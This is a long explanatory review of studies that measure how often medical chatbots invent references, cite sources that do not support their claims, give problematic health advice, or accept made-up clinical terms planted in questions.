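When a user asks a web-searching chatbot how long to take an antibiotic, the model writes one or more search queries. A search engine returns a list of pages, and software fetches text from some of them. Other chatbots search a fixed collection of documents. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes the usual set-up, in which software cuts the documents into chunks and converts each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then retrieves the chunks whose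 numbers are closest to those of the question. Either way, the model receives the retrieved text along with the question, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation.

The model then writes its answer as it always does. The retrieved text makes some continuations much more probable, but the model can still draw on its training, and nothing in the process ensures that a linked page supports the sentence before it. The link may be dead or invented, or it may lead to a real page about something else. The page may also be on the right subject but not say what the chatbot claims.

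Misreported pages are the hardest of these errors to notice, because the link opens a real page on the right topic. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an answer in which GPT-4, with search on, recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, whose current runs one way. The cited page was about defibrillators, but it mentioned only biphasic ones, which use a lower current that runs both ways.

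In *Prompt matters*, a 2024 evaluation of chatbot answers about a urological condition, two reviewers recorded separately whether a citation led to the right source and whether the page contained the information. Some links led to the wrong page, but that page still contained the right information. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, from October 2026, adds the question of whether the source is good enough for the user's purpose. For example, a small trial in adults can fully support a sentence but be a poor basis for treating a child.

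### Dead links and invented ones

A link can fail because somebody took the page down or because the page never existed. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separated these cases by looking up each failed link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They called the link stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it didn't. Some links they called hallucinated may therefore have pointed to real pages that were never archived.

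They applied the test to ten systems' answers to 100 research queries in finance, science and technology. The share of hallucinated links ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for the "deep research" version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, an agent that runs many searches and writes a long report. Together, the two deep research agents had a rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. However, Gemini's agent supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links, so the comparison mostly reflects that one product. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for ordinary search, and about two-thirds of its failed links had once worked.

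Results for medicine were poor in a second test, which used 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields. On health questions, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These figures combine stale and hallucinated links, and they probably include some working ones, because many websites block automated visits. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 links that their software couldn't classify, 89% were live or accessible behind a block.

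Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests links, and let them correct their answers before finishing. The share of dead links fell below 1% for all three, including a drop from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A much smaller model, GPT-5-nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links it had already flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds of correction. The program can't detect whether a working page supports the claim it is cited for.

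### Invented references, with search available

Thirteen health sciences librarians in Massachusetts tested six chat tools in August and September 2024 for *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026). They asked for articles on "teach-back", in which patients explain their discharge instructions in their own words, and on how low-bacteria diets relate to sepsis or length of stay. They then asked for more articles, up to three times.

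OpenEvidence, a medical chatbot whose free version is limited to healthcare providers, invented no citations. Perplexity, a general search chatbot, invented 10 of its 334 citations, and ChatGPT invented 125 of 177. The librarians used whichever version they had access to, which for ChatGPT was often GPT-4o mini, so the gap reflects products that were free in 2024. They counted citations with a wrong year or volume as real.

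Every OpenEvidence citation was relevant to its topic, compared with only about a third of the results from a simple PubMed search. But PubMed gives everyone who types the same search the same list, while most of the chatbots gave different librarians different articles, which makes the chatbots a poor basis for a systematic review. Ettien and colleagues chose not to assess whether the tools summarised the articles correctly, so their study shows that OpenEvidence's citations were real and relevant, but not whether they supported its claims.

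A year later, on 20 August 2025, the British surgical researchers Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy asked nine chatbots six questions that patients might ask, such as what the risks of gallbladder removal are. They asked each question with and without a request for references, and collected 1,249 references (*Trust, truth and transparency*, 2026). Five chatbots gave no hallucinated references: ChatGPT-5 Think, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4 and two versions of Perplexity. Grok 3 had the highest rate at 34%, but that is only about 10 of 29 references.

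Sidhu and colleagues counted irrelevant sources as hallucinated, so zero hallucinations is a stronger result here than in the librarians' test, but they did not compare the sources with the claims. They also rated the quality of each source from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 had the lowest average, 2.39, although only 1.9% of its references were hallucinated. It relied heavily on health portals, news sites and blogs, and it cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers.

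Perplexity did far worse in a test from March 2026. In *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research*, De Caro, Della Rocca and colleagues (2026) asked four free chatbots, in Italian, for ten articles on each of three health subjects. They made each request three times, so they asked each chatbot for 90 references in total. Grok gave 71 that matched a real article exactly, and ChatGPT gave 46. Meta AI produced a single list of ten, all wrong. The total of 128 exact matches across the four chatbots leaves 11 for Perplexity.

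The two studies disagree about Perplexity partly because they accepted different kinds of sources. De Caro and colleagues accepted only journal articles and excluded guidelines, institutional reports and websites, which Perplexity often gave instead. Sidhu and colleagues would have accepted a hospital's web page. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because De Caro and colleagues also found many completely false references among those that Perplexity presented as articles. The language, the free guest version and the demand for exactly ten articles may all have contributed, but neither study can separate their effects. De Caro and colleagues had also planned to include OpenEvidence, but dropped it because it allowed guests only one question.

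*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) left web search available, as it would be for an ordinary user, but did not control or record its use, so it isn't clear how often the chatbot searched. In February and March 2026, five medical students each asked 70 questions based on the guideline recommendations of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 2,736 references they received, 49.34% were correct in every detail and 7.13% were counted as fabricated, a category that included real studies missing from PubMed.

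The title was wrong in 30.7% of the references, and ChatGPT sometimes blended the titles of two similar papers. Copying titles from search results is unlikely to produce such errors, so many of these references probably came from the model's training data. Without a record of the searches, though, we can't treat the 7.13% as the rate for ChatGPT with or without search.

Bernstein and colleagues call the 49.34% an upper bound on citation reliability because a perfectly formatted reference may not support the claim it is cited for. This is true only if "reliable" means free of any error. Many references with small errors still lead to the right paper, so the share that support their claims could be higher or lower than that.

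### SourceCheckup: from references to statements

A checker has to read a source to judge whether it supports a claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, automated this with a procedure called SourceCheckup. They used 1,200 web pages: 400 from the Mayo Clinic's site for patients, 400 from UpToDate, a reference work for physicians, and 400 from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. GPT-4 wrote one question from each page. On 20 January 2024, the researchers put the questions to five systems and asked for a short answer with a list of sources. Only one of the five, a version of GPT-4 connected to Bing, could search the web.

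GPT-4 then split each answer into statements that could be tested separately. For example, a sentence about a gene variant linked to iron overload gave separate disease rates for men and women, so it became two statements. Software downloaded the linked pages, and GPT-4 compared every statement with every page cited in the same answer.

Wu and colleagues counted a statement as supported if any page linked in the answer supported it. They chose this rule because some chatbots put a link after each sentence and others list all their links at the end, which makes it hard to tell which source belongs to which statement. The rule is lenient, since a statement can pass even if the link beside it is wrong.

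Finally, three physicians judged 284 pairs of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority verdict on 88.0% of them.

SourceCheckup has three measures:

- Link validity is the share of links that return a readable page.
- Statement-level support is the share of statements that at least one cited page supports.
- Response-level support is the share of answers in which every statement has support.

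| System, January 2024 | Link validity | Statement-level support | Response-level support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 99.2% | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4 | 69.2% | 42.2% | 22.7% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62.1% | 25.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral Medium | 53.6% | 21.9% | 12.4% |
| Gemini Pro | 41.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |

When GPT-4 used search, nearly all of its links worked, but 30.6% of its statements were unsupported and 45.7% of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Irrelevant pages contributed little to this, since only 4.1% of the working links supported nothing in the answer. That share was 43.6% for GPT-4 without search and about two-thirds for the other three systems.

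The figure of 30% for unsupported statements probably overstates how often GPT-4 with search misreported the pages it cited. More than 20% of its answers gave no sources, although the prompt asked for them, and a statement without a source can't count as supported. Leaving out a fifth of the answers raises response-level support from 54.3% to about 68% (54.3 / 0.80). If the omitted answers were of ordinary length, statement-level support rises to about 87%.

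Support also varied greatly with the kind of question. When GPT-4 used web search, its cited sources fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to the Mayo Clinic questions, compared with around 30% for the Reddit questions. GPT-4 wrote each Mayo Clinic question from a page on the site, so at least one page answers it, and Bing can find that page. Someone describing their own symptoms on a forum may need information from several places and may have started from a false premise. The Reddit result is probably the better guide to what patients received from such a tool in 2024.

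SourceCheckup tests whether the cited page supports a statement, not whether the statement is true, so a false statement passes if the page contains the same error. Wu and colleagues preferred to measure support because doctors often disagree about whether a medical claim is fully factual, and because a supported claim at least gives the reader a source to check. Some unsupported statements contradict the source they cite. Stanford HAI describes an answer in which GPT-4 with search wrote that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, citing a source that had concluded the opposite.

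### HalluHard: harder questions and longer conversations

By early 2026, models with search were scoring close to perfect on short factual questions, with GPT-5 answering 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test designed to stay difficult when models can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 on legal cases, 250 on research papers, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on computer programming.

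GPT-5-mini generated the medical questions from guidelines published before 2023, such as those of Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The questions are open-ended and in the style of an exam. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, with examples of their targets. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half with more than 1,000 citations and half with between 5 and 30.

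After the first answer, another language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions, one after the other. Every question came with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. Because scoring was expensive, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of the legal, research and medical fields, and sampled up to five claims from each answer. This gave at most 1,500 claims per model in each field.

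For each claim, an automatic judge searched for the cited work and read its text, including PDF files, to check whether the reference was correct and whether the source contained the claim's content. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either check. In one example, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, so a check of the reference alone would have missed the error.

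Fan and colleagues ran two of the models both with and without search. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinated, except for programming, where it gives the share of answers containing invented software packages or functions.

| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
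| The same with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| The same with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |

A true claim about kinase inhibitors counts as hallucinated if the document cited for it doesn't contain it, so Claude Opus 4.5's rate of 85.6% on medical guidelines doesn't measure how often it was wrong about medicine. Without search, a model has to produce from memory both the fact and a document that states it, in enough detail for a judge to check the claim against the document. The judge may also have missed support elsewhere in a long guideline, because it saw only about 1,500 words of retrieved text per claim.

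Search helped most on the medical and research questions. It cut Opus 4.5's error rate on guidelines by about two-thirds and GPT-5.2's by about one-third. It did not help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus 4.5 on programming, and both rates rose slightly. Both models are several releases old, so these figures are better evidence of how search affects errors than of the error rate in December 2026.

### Real references with unsupported claims

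For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately. Search reduced reference failures from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. Content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2.

Since a claim is hallucinated if either check fails, subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the claims that cited a real work correctly and misreported what it said:

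GPT-5.2 with search: 52.6% − 6.4% = 46.2%

Opus 4.5 with search: 29.6% − 7.0% = 22.6%

Even if a link checker and a bibliographic database had removed every faulty reference, nearly half of GPT-5.2's remaining claims (46.2 / 93.6) and about a quarter of Opus 4.5's would have lacked support. A chatbot can therefore score zero on a test like Sidhu and colleagues' and still cite real sources that don't support its claims.

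This happens because the search engine returns a title or web address as a short, complete string that the model only has to copy, whereas the model has to write the claim itself. It may have seen only an abstract or a few lines from the search results, and it can fill the gaps with whatever its training makes probable. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDF files from the links they retrieved, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. In such cases a model can cite a paper correctly but describe a method or result that it never read.

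This may also explain some of the difference between the two models. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. An encyclopedia article is an open web page that states facts plainly, so a claim copied from it will usually be supported by it. Sidhu and colleagues marked ChatGPT-5 down for relying on such pages and gave high scores to chatbots that cited journals. A chatbot that moves from Wikipedia to primary research it can't fully read can improve its source quality while lowering its source support, so a doctor needs both scores to judge it.

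In HalluHard, the hallucination rate also rose from the first answer to the later ones in the three fields where the models had to cite sources. A model processes the whole conversation before each reply, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later. Most of the medical comparisons cleared the chat or opened a new session before each question, so they would have missed this increase. A patient who asks a chatbot follow-up questions about an operation is having a conversation more like those in HalluHard.

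## Answers to clinical questions graded by experts

Checking a chatbot's sources won't catch bad medical advice that it gives without citing anything. To test the advice itself, researchers usually write a set of clinical questions, put them to one or more chatbots, and have specialists score each answer for accuracy and often for completeness. In many of these studies, an invented fact, a missing warning, and a treatment recommended more broadly than in the guidelines all lower the same score, so readers can't tell from a low score whether the chatbot made something up or just gave poor advice.

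### Doctors' questions to ChatGPT in 2023

For *Accuracy and Reliability of Chatbot Responses to Physician Questions*, Goodman, Patrinely and colleagues (2023) recruited 33 physicians from 17 specialties at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They asked each physician for six questions, half with a yes-or-no answer and half that called for a description or a list, and collected 180. The answers had to be uncontroversial and unchanged since the beginning of 2021, because GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was trained on text that ended around then.

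The physician who wrote each question also graded ChatGPT's answer, from 1 to 6 for accuracy and from 1 to 3 for completeness. The median accuracy score was 5, meaning "nearly all correct". Graders gave 39.4% of the answers full marks and called 8.3% completely incorrect. One answer in five scored 2 or lower, which the median does not show.

One physician asked which oral antibiotics can treat MRSA, a staphylococcal infection that resists many drugs. ChatGPT listed some suitable ones but included others that don't come in oral form and left out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, one of the most important. The answer scored 3 for accuracy and 1 for completeness. Using two scales can separate false statements from omissions, but the accuracy score still covers several kinds of falsehood. ChatGPT scored 1 for accuracy when it put a melanoma 1.2 mm deep in stage IA instead of IB. A student might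 make the same mistake in applying a staging table, which is very different from inventing a journal article.

Goodman and colleagues then re-asked 34 of the 36 worst-answered questions 8 to 17 days later. The median score rose from 2 to 4, with 26 answers better, 7 unchanged and 1 worse. They saw a clear trend for improvement and suggested that updates and user feedback might explain it. But they re-asked only the questions ChatGPT had answered badly, and its answers vary from one attempt to the next. If it had a constant 80% chance of answering any question acceptably, about 27 of the 34 would get acceptable answers on a second try. Chance alone would produce fewer than that because some questions are harder than others, but the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

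A second comparison avoids this problem. Two of the authors had written 44 questions on melanoma and immunotherapy and graded GPT-3.5's answers. About 90 days later, they put all 44 to GPT-4, including those that GPT-3.5 had answered well. The average score rose from 5.2 for GPT-3.5 to 5.7 for GPT-4. But the two graders agreed no better than chance on the completeness of GPT-4's answers (a weighted kappa of 0.01). This may be partly because they gave most answers top marks, which leaves few differences between answers for them to agree on.

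### The BMJ Open audit

*Generative artificial intelligence-driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (Tiller, Marcon and colleagues, BMJ Open, April 2026) is the best-known recent study of this kind. In February 2025, the researchers asked Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok the same 50 questions. The "250 questions" in news reports are these 50 questions counted once for each chatbot.

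The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, with ten on each topic. Examples in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice* (Hedrih, 2026) include "Does 5G cause cancer?" and "Which supplements are best for overall health?" Half the questions were closed, often with a single correct answer, and the rest were open-ended, typically calling for a list.

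Two experts in each topic rated the answers as non-problematic, somewhat problematic or highly problematic. *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a press release from the journal's publisher, BMJ Group, defines a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if followed without professional guidance. The raters also looked for false balance, in which an answer presents a settled question as an open debate. An answer can be problematic in this sense without containing anything invented, so the headline figure of 49.6% measures how many answers gave poor advice and is not a hallucination rate.

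The published totals give the full breakdown by type of question.

| Rating | Open-ended (125 answers) | Closed (125 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-problematic | 51 (41%) | 75 (60%) |
| Somewhat problematic | 34 (27%) | 41 (33%) |
| Highly problematic | 40 (32%) | 9 (7%) |

Highly problematic answers were more than four times as common for open-ended questions as for closed ones. This may be partly because open-ended answers are longer, and a list of eight supplements is more likely to include a useless one than a single recommendation is. The questions' premises probably matter too. A chatbot can answer "Does 5G cause cancer?" with a simple no, but a good answer to "Which supplements are best for overall health?" has to begin by challenging the idea that healthy people need any. Goodman and colleagues found almost no difference between descriptive and yes-or-no questions, with average scores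 of 4.3 and 4.5. Their physicians had picked questions with sound premises and settled answers, which suggests that an open-ended format by itself lowers answer quality less than the audit's table implies.

The five chatbots did not differ significantly in overall quality. Eickhoff (2026), in *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*, reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT's and 50% of Meta AI's. BMJ Group's release gives 58% as the share of Grok's answers that were "highly problematic", which can't be right. Grok would then account for 29 of the 49 highly problematic answers in the whole audit, but the overall count of problematic answers adds up only if those 29 include both grades of problematic answer.

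Only two of the 250 answers were refusals, both from Meta AI and both described in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). When asked about the best anabolic steroids for building muscle, Meta AI replied that it could not give information on the illegal use of substances. When asked about alternatives to chemotherapy, it suggested consulting a medical professional. Tiller thought both responses were reasonable. In the steroid reply, however, Meta AI was following a rule about forbidden subjects, not admitting that it didn't know the answer, so at most one of the 250 answers was a true abstention.

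The chatbots did invent some references in a separate part of the audit. The researchers asked each chatbot for 25 lists of ten scientific references, one list with each closed question. The chatbots returned about 81% of the references requested, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice*. The median completeness score was 40%, and the middle half of the scores lay between 20% and 67%. The faults included wrong authors, broken links and papers that didn't exist, so the score doesn't measure the rate of fabrication.

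None of the five chatbots produced a fully accurate list. This is a very strict standard, because even if 90% of a chatbot's references were perfect, only about 35% of its ten-item lists would be (0.9 to the tenth power). Still, a chatbot that good should have produced eight or nine perfect lists in 25 attempts.

### Loaded questions and old models

Tiller and colleagues wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, and they acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. They also chose topics where misinformation is plentiful. Eickhoff estimates that about a quarter of the answers on vaccines and cancer were problematic. If so, the share on the other three topics must have been about two-thirds for the total to reach 49.6%, and an audit limited to vaccines and cancer would have found a much lower overall share. The comparison between topics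 is uncertain because a different pair of experts graded each topic, and the nutrition experts may have been stricter.

Eickhoff answers the objection by saying that the conditions were realistic, because most people use the free versions and don't word their health questions carefully. This is only partly convincing, because a carelessly worded question differs from one designed to mislead, and a sample of 50 designed questions can't show how often real users ask similar ones.

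*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos and colleagues, 2026) tested four chatbots on requests for medical advice that were more ordinary than the audit's questions. According to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, the share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama, and the share of unsafe answers was between 5% and 13%. These rates are lower than the audit's 49.6% and 19.6%, although the definitions differ. The audit's loaded questions probably raised its figures, but problematic answers were still common with the more ordinary questions.

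The unsafe answers in such studies often show bad judgement. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), a journal editorial, lists failures by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Llama. Their answers left out emergency precautions related to miscarriage, recommended that infants drink water, and described heartburn as probably harmless without considering the patient's history. A check for made-up facts would miss the omitted precautions and probably the false reassurance.

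A chatbot's score can depend on where the questions come from. *Evaluation of ChatGPT as a supplementary tool for pituitary adenomas* (November 2025) found that ChatGPT correctly answered 78.3% of guideline-based questions about these tumours of the pituitary gland, 71.7% of patients' questions, and 47.4% of questions from question banks. The overall score of 55.8% is a poor guide to how it performed on any of the three types.

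The other objection to the audit is that its models were 14 months out of date when it appeared, and some were already old in February 2025. Hedrih, citing the paper, lists Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 2 and ChatGPT 3.5. The inclusion of ChatGPT 3.5 is puzzling, because the Massachusetts librarians who tried ChatGPT in the summer of 2024 were often already getting GPT-4o mini. If the label is correct, the audit's ChatGPT results describe a model from 2022. A search-connected product of late 2026 could do much better or make different mistakes, which can only be determined by asking the questions again.

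### The same questions twenty months apart

Ekenci and Altan (2026), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods*, tested two versions of ChatGPT on questions about testicular cancer. Two urologists wrote 61 questions from the topics in the European Association of Urology's patient leaflet. The researchers put identically worded questions to ChatGPT-4o on 22 December 2024 and to ChatGPT-5.6 Luna on 8 August 2026, using the public website without an account and a new chat for each question. Two urologists then compared every answer with the guidelines in force that year, so the newer model's answers were judged against newer recommendations.

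The number of fully accurate answers rose from 53 (86.9%) in 2024 to 57 (93.4%) in 2026. The 2024 result dates from two months before the BMJ Open audit, in which experts found 48% of ChatGPT's answers free of problems. The ChatGPT versions may have differed, but much of the gap must come from differences in the questions and the scoring. A patient who asks about the stages of testicular cancer is more likely to get an accurate answer than one who asks which supplements to buy.

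The improvement from 2024 to 2026 was not statistically significant, but the study had almost no chance of finding a significant one. Four answers went from inaccurate to accurate and none went the other way. The test that Ekenci and Altan used counts only answers whose status changed, and the probability that four changes would all go in the same direction by luck is

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125,

which is exactly the P value they report. To get below the usual limit of 0.05, the newer model would have had to correct six of the eight inaccurate answers from 2024 without making any new errors. The result is therefore weak evidence of improvement, and no evidence that accuracy stayed the same.

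The evidence of improvement is stronger on a finer scale. The urologists had rated four of the 2024 answers incorrect and four partly accurate but misleading. In 2026 no answer was rated incorrect, and four were still rated misleading. Seven answers moved up at least one category and none moved down, which would happen by chance about 1.6% of the time by the same calculation. But Ekenci and Altan did not plan that test, and the graders knew which model had written each answer.

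The remaining errors all concerned staging and treatment. ChatGPT still oversimplified stage III disease, in which doctors must consider both how far the tumour has spread and the level of certain proteins in the blood after surgery. It also still said radiotherapy was useful for more patients than the guidelines recommend. One of the corrected answers had presented rare complications of a testicular implant as routine risks. All these answers described real treatments and risks too broadly rather than inventing them, and a patient could not easily spot the errors.

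The urologists' ratings of general quality rose from 3.75 to 4.82 on a five-point scale, a much larger increase than in accuracy. The newer answers were longer and better organised, both of which raise scores on such scales. A hospital that chose a chatbot based on these ratings could get clearer writing with the same errors about radiotherapy.

Ekenci and Altan also asked for references after every answer and found no fabricated ones in either year, though they could not rule out that ChatGPT had searched the web without being told to. The share of sources that fully supported the claims they were cited for rose from 80.1% in 2024 to 86.4% in 2026, but the number that gave no support at all rose from zero to six. One of the six was a trial of two radiotherapy doses, which ChatGPT cited for a comparison of radiotherapy with surveillance. The lack of fabricated references does not hold for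 every medical subject or chatbot. In the rosacea study, published in August 2026, the fabricated share ranged from 18.2% to 50.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and from 10.0% to 58.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions.

Repeat tests can show larger gains when the earlier model was weaker. Ekenci and Altan cite a two-year study by Paslı and Günenç Beşer in which accuracy on the same 120 anatomy questions rose from 45.8% with ChatGPT-3.5 to 73.3% with ChatGPT-4o and 86.7% with ChatGPT-5. However, anatomy questions depend mostly on recall, whereas the errors that persisted in the testicular cancer study involved fitting a recommendation to a particular patient.

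Ying, Zeng and colleagues (November 2026) also found wide differences between current chatbots. In *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, they put 11 popular Google queries about a wrist injury to four chatbots. Eight of the 44 answers were inaccurate or misleading, though the reviewers judged none of them potentially harmful. All eight came from Microsoft Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. With only 11 questions per chatbot, that ranking could easily change.

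### General models against medical ones

Kim and colleagues gave 11 models, some general and some with extra training on medical text, seven tasks designed to provoke hallucinations. The general models did better than the medical ones. Recent general models such as o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash typically resisted hallucination well from the start, while older models, including the medical ones, often began with much lower resistance.

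This doesn't prove that medical training makes a model worse, because medical models such as Meditron and Med-Alpaca differ from the leading commercial systems in size and age as well as in training. Med-Alpaca, for example, is a 13-billion-parameter model from April 2023. A fair test would compare one model before and after medical training. Buyers can still learn from the result that a medical label doesn't guarantee better answers.

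Kim and colleagues also prompted the models to reason step by step, which gave the recent models moderate but consistent gains. Search was less dependable because it helped less when a model could not reconcile the retrieved text with what it had already learned.

Physicians looked for hallucinations in models' responses to case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put the events of a case in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. The physicians marked each hallucinated passage, chose its type from a list, and rated its risk from 0 (none) to 5 (catastrophic). In one case, a model wrongly listed an irregular pulse among the patient's findings in the emergency department.

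The type of task can suggest why a model made an error. When a model puts events in the wrong order, the case record contained all the information it needed, so it more likely misread the record or reasoned badly than lacked medical knowledge. A wrong diagnosis is harder to explain, because the model may have lacked a fact, reasoned badly, or made a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong. The physicians could see the errors but not the process that produced them, so any explanation drawn from such an audit is partly inference. Kim and colleagues define hallucination broadly, so the invented pulse finding and a poor diagnosis count towards the same total.

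They also surveyed 70 clinicians in several countries about the tools they used, the hallucinations they had encountered and what they did about them. A group of 70 is too small to represent the doctors of any one country, and people who had noticed errors may have been more willing to take part. We also can't learn much about how often hallucinations occur by asking clinicians whether they have ever seen one. If 1% of answers contained a hallucination, a clinician who had read 300 answers would have a 95% chance of having seen at least one. The survey also can't count errors that nobody noticed. It does provide evidence that the problem occurs in working life, and some idea of how clinicians respond.

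### Medical chatbots built by users

Many people who want medical advice from ChatGPT use a customised version. Any user can publish one in OpenAI's GPT Store by adding a name, instructions and tools. For *Do No Harm?*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026) searched the store in January 2026 with 171 medical keywords and identified 6,233 customised medical chatbots. One account had published 690 of them, and more than 90% had no user ratings.

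The researchers tested 1,500 chatbots: the 1,000 most used, 250 from the middle of the range of use and 250 from the bottom. They gave each chatbot a clinical scenario from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, five times. No physician graded the answers. The main measure of factual accuracy was G-Eval, in which a language model scores the answers, and between 25% and 30% of the chatbots scored below 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

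That percentage depends heavily on the scoring method. Only 37% of the chatbots reached the researchers' threshold on BARTScore, which uses another language model to estimate how well an answer matches a reference text, and 41% did on a measure of similarity in meaning. The same 1,500 chatbots could therefore be reported as mostly reliable or mostly unreliable. Ogundoyin and colleagues also count incomplete and irrelevant answers as hallucinations, so even the G-Eval figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots invent information. And a narrow test with examination material can't show how one of these chatbots would respond to a worried patient describing their symptoms.

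The comparison with popularity is more informative because the researchers scored all the chatbots in the same way. Among the 1,000 most used, accuracy had almost no relation to the number of conversations (a correlation of −0.03) or to reviews. Patients therefore can't judge whether a medical chatbot's answers are right by how many people have used it.

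## Clinical questions with false details planted in them

Specialists who grade a chatbot's answers can disagree about which answer is right. Testers can avoid this by including a detail they know is false in the question, such as a disease that doesn't exist. Any answer that treats the disease as real is then wrong. The test measures whether a model challenges a false premise, and a model that answers accurate questions well may still fail it.

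### Drugs with no role in migraine

In an early test of this kind, reported in *The utility of ChatGPT in the assessment of literature*, Moskatel and Zhang (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 in April 2023 whether each of 47 real drugs was effective for preventing migraine, and requested three citations "if they exist". Five of the drugs were negative controls, test items that should produce no result. Moskatel and Zhang had confirmed that nobody had published studies of them for migraine and that doctors didn't prescribe them for it.

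ChatGPT got one of the five right, saying there was no evidence for acarbose, a diabetes drug. It reported some evidence for methotrexate and natalizumab, and limited evidence or research for famotidine and ceftriaxone. It made up three references for each of these four drugs. One was to a nonexistent preliminary study of famotidine combined with a painkiller, and came with a summary of how well the combination had worked.

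For the 14 drugs that regulators had approved or guidelines firmly supported, 26 of the 42 references were real. A test limited to well-known treatments would therefore have made ChatGPT look much better. The wording of the question also allowed ChatGPT to answer without inventing studies, and it listed none for six of the 47 drugs, including acarbose.

### One invented term in each vignette

In an August 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York tested six models on 300 vignettes, in short and long versions. Physicians wrote the vignettes and planted one made-up test, sign or disease in each. Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025) gives hallucination rates from 50% to 82.7% for the models at their default settings. GPT-4o did best, at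 53%, and a distilled version of DeepSeek did worst. The 50% figure is lower than GPT-4o's rate, so it may come from only one of the two vignette lengths.

The models often added details of their own. HealthDay quotes a chatbot that described "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches. Those are common symptoms of real illnesses, and the chatbot may have taken them from the vignette and attached them to the invented name.

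An invented example shows how the scoring works. A 58-year-old woman has had a fever and a hot, swollen knee for two days. Her serum quendolase is 84 units, and the normal range is below 20. The chatbot is asked what this suggests and what the doctor should do next. Quendolase doesn't exist, but the other details are ordinary. Omar and colleagues counted a reply as a hallucination if the chatbot endorsed the fictional detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid. A reply passed if the chatbot expressed uncertainty, flagged a possible mistake or didn't mention the detail.

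| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "The raised quendolase confirms a bacterial infection of the joint." | Accepted |
| "Quendolase is an enzyme from damaged cartilage, so this could also be arthritis." | Accepted, with an invented explanation |
| "I don't recognise quendolase. Please check the laboratory report, and draw fluid from the knee today." | Caught |
| "Fever with a hot, swollen knee may mean an infected joint. Draw fluid from the knee today." | Caught, because it leaves quendolase out |
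| "I'm not sure about quendolase, but a value this high supports infection." | Unclear |

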